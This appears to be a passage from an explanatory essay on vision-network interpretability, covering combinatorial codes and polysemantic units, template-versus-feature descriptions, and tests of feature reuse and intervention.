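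The units of computation may also be hard to recognise because no single unit holds a feature. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) proposes that a network assigns each feature a code, meaning a set of units that all perform the same computation. For example, units 1 and 2 might each compute ReLU(window + wheel − 1), while units 2 and 3 each compute ReLU(snout + ear − 1). Unit 2 receives all four inputs, so an image with a window and a snout would wrongly activate it. Units 1 and 3 would stay off, so neither code would be complete.

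Unit 2 is therefore polysemantic, like the InceptionV1 unit that responds to both cats' faces and cars. Finding out what classes really share would require comparing codes instead of units. Adler and colleagues recovered complete codes from the signs of the weights in some small networks that computed logical formulas, and in one trained on a one-dimensional version of a vision task. Most of their evidence comes from networks with a single hidden layer, so it is unclear how far the method extends to photograph classifiers.

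Some researchers doubt that everything a network does corresponds to a feature, even one spread over several units. A computer program may use a counter that corresponds to nothing in its input or output, and a network may contain similar intermediate results. Calling something a "trunk feature" also doesn't explain how the network detects trunks. These doubts are reasons not to expect a complete list of meaningful features, but they don't undermine particular findings such as the curve detectors, for which researchers have traced the inputs and rebuilt the circuit.

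### What remains of the distinction

The claim that some deep networks match patterns and others don't is no longer tenable, at least for ReLU networks. More specific claims are still tenable, including claims about whether templates or features give the shorter description of a network. On the small grid, a sliding template for a five-pixel letter takes five weights. Two bar detectors take six weights in total, and each letter needs two more to combine them. For two letters, templates and bar detectors each need ten weights, but for all nine letters made of one full horizontal and one full vertical bar, templates need 45 and bar detectors need 24. Which description is shorter therefore depends on how many objects one wants to explain. It can also depend on the range of images and the accuracy required, so a claim of this kind should include them.

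A claim about reuse across classes depends less on which description we choose, because neither theorem restricts which units build A(x) or which features determine the kernel. A researcher can list the units that contribute to A(x) for pictures of cars and for pictures of buses, then check how many appear in both lists and whether those units respond to the same part in each. The second check is needed because a unit can contribute to two classes for unrelated reasons, as unit 2 does.

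Intervening on the network is the most demanding of these tests because it can distinguish systems that give identical outputs for every image, such as the two-unit network and its four-template equivalent. The result depends on what the researcher changes. Ablating a single unit may disturb several codes at once, and a second circuit may hide the damage. Tests of reuse and intervention can also lead to different conclusions about the same network. For example, templates built from shared edge detectors would pass a test for reuse, but moving a trunk feature would not affect them.
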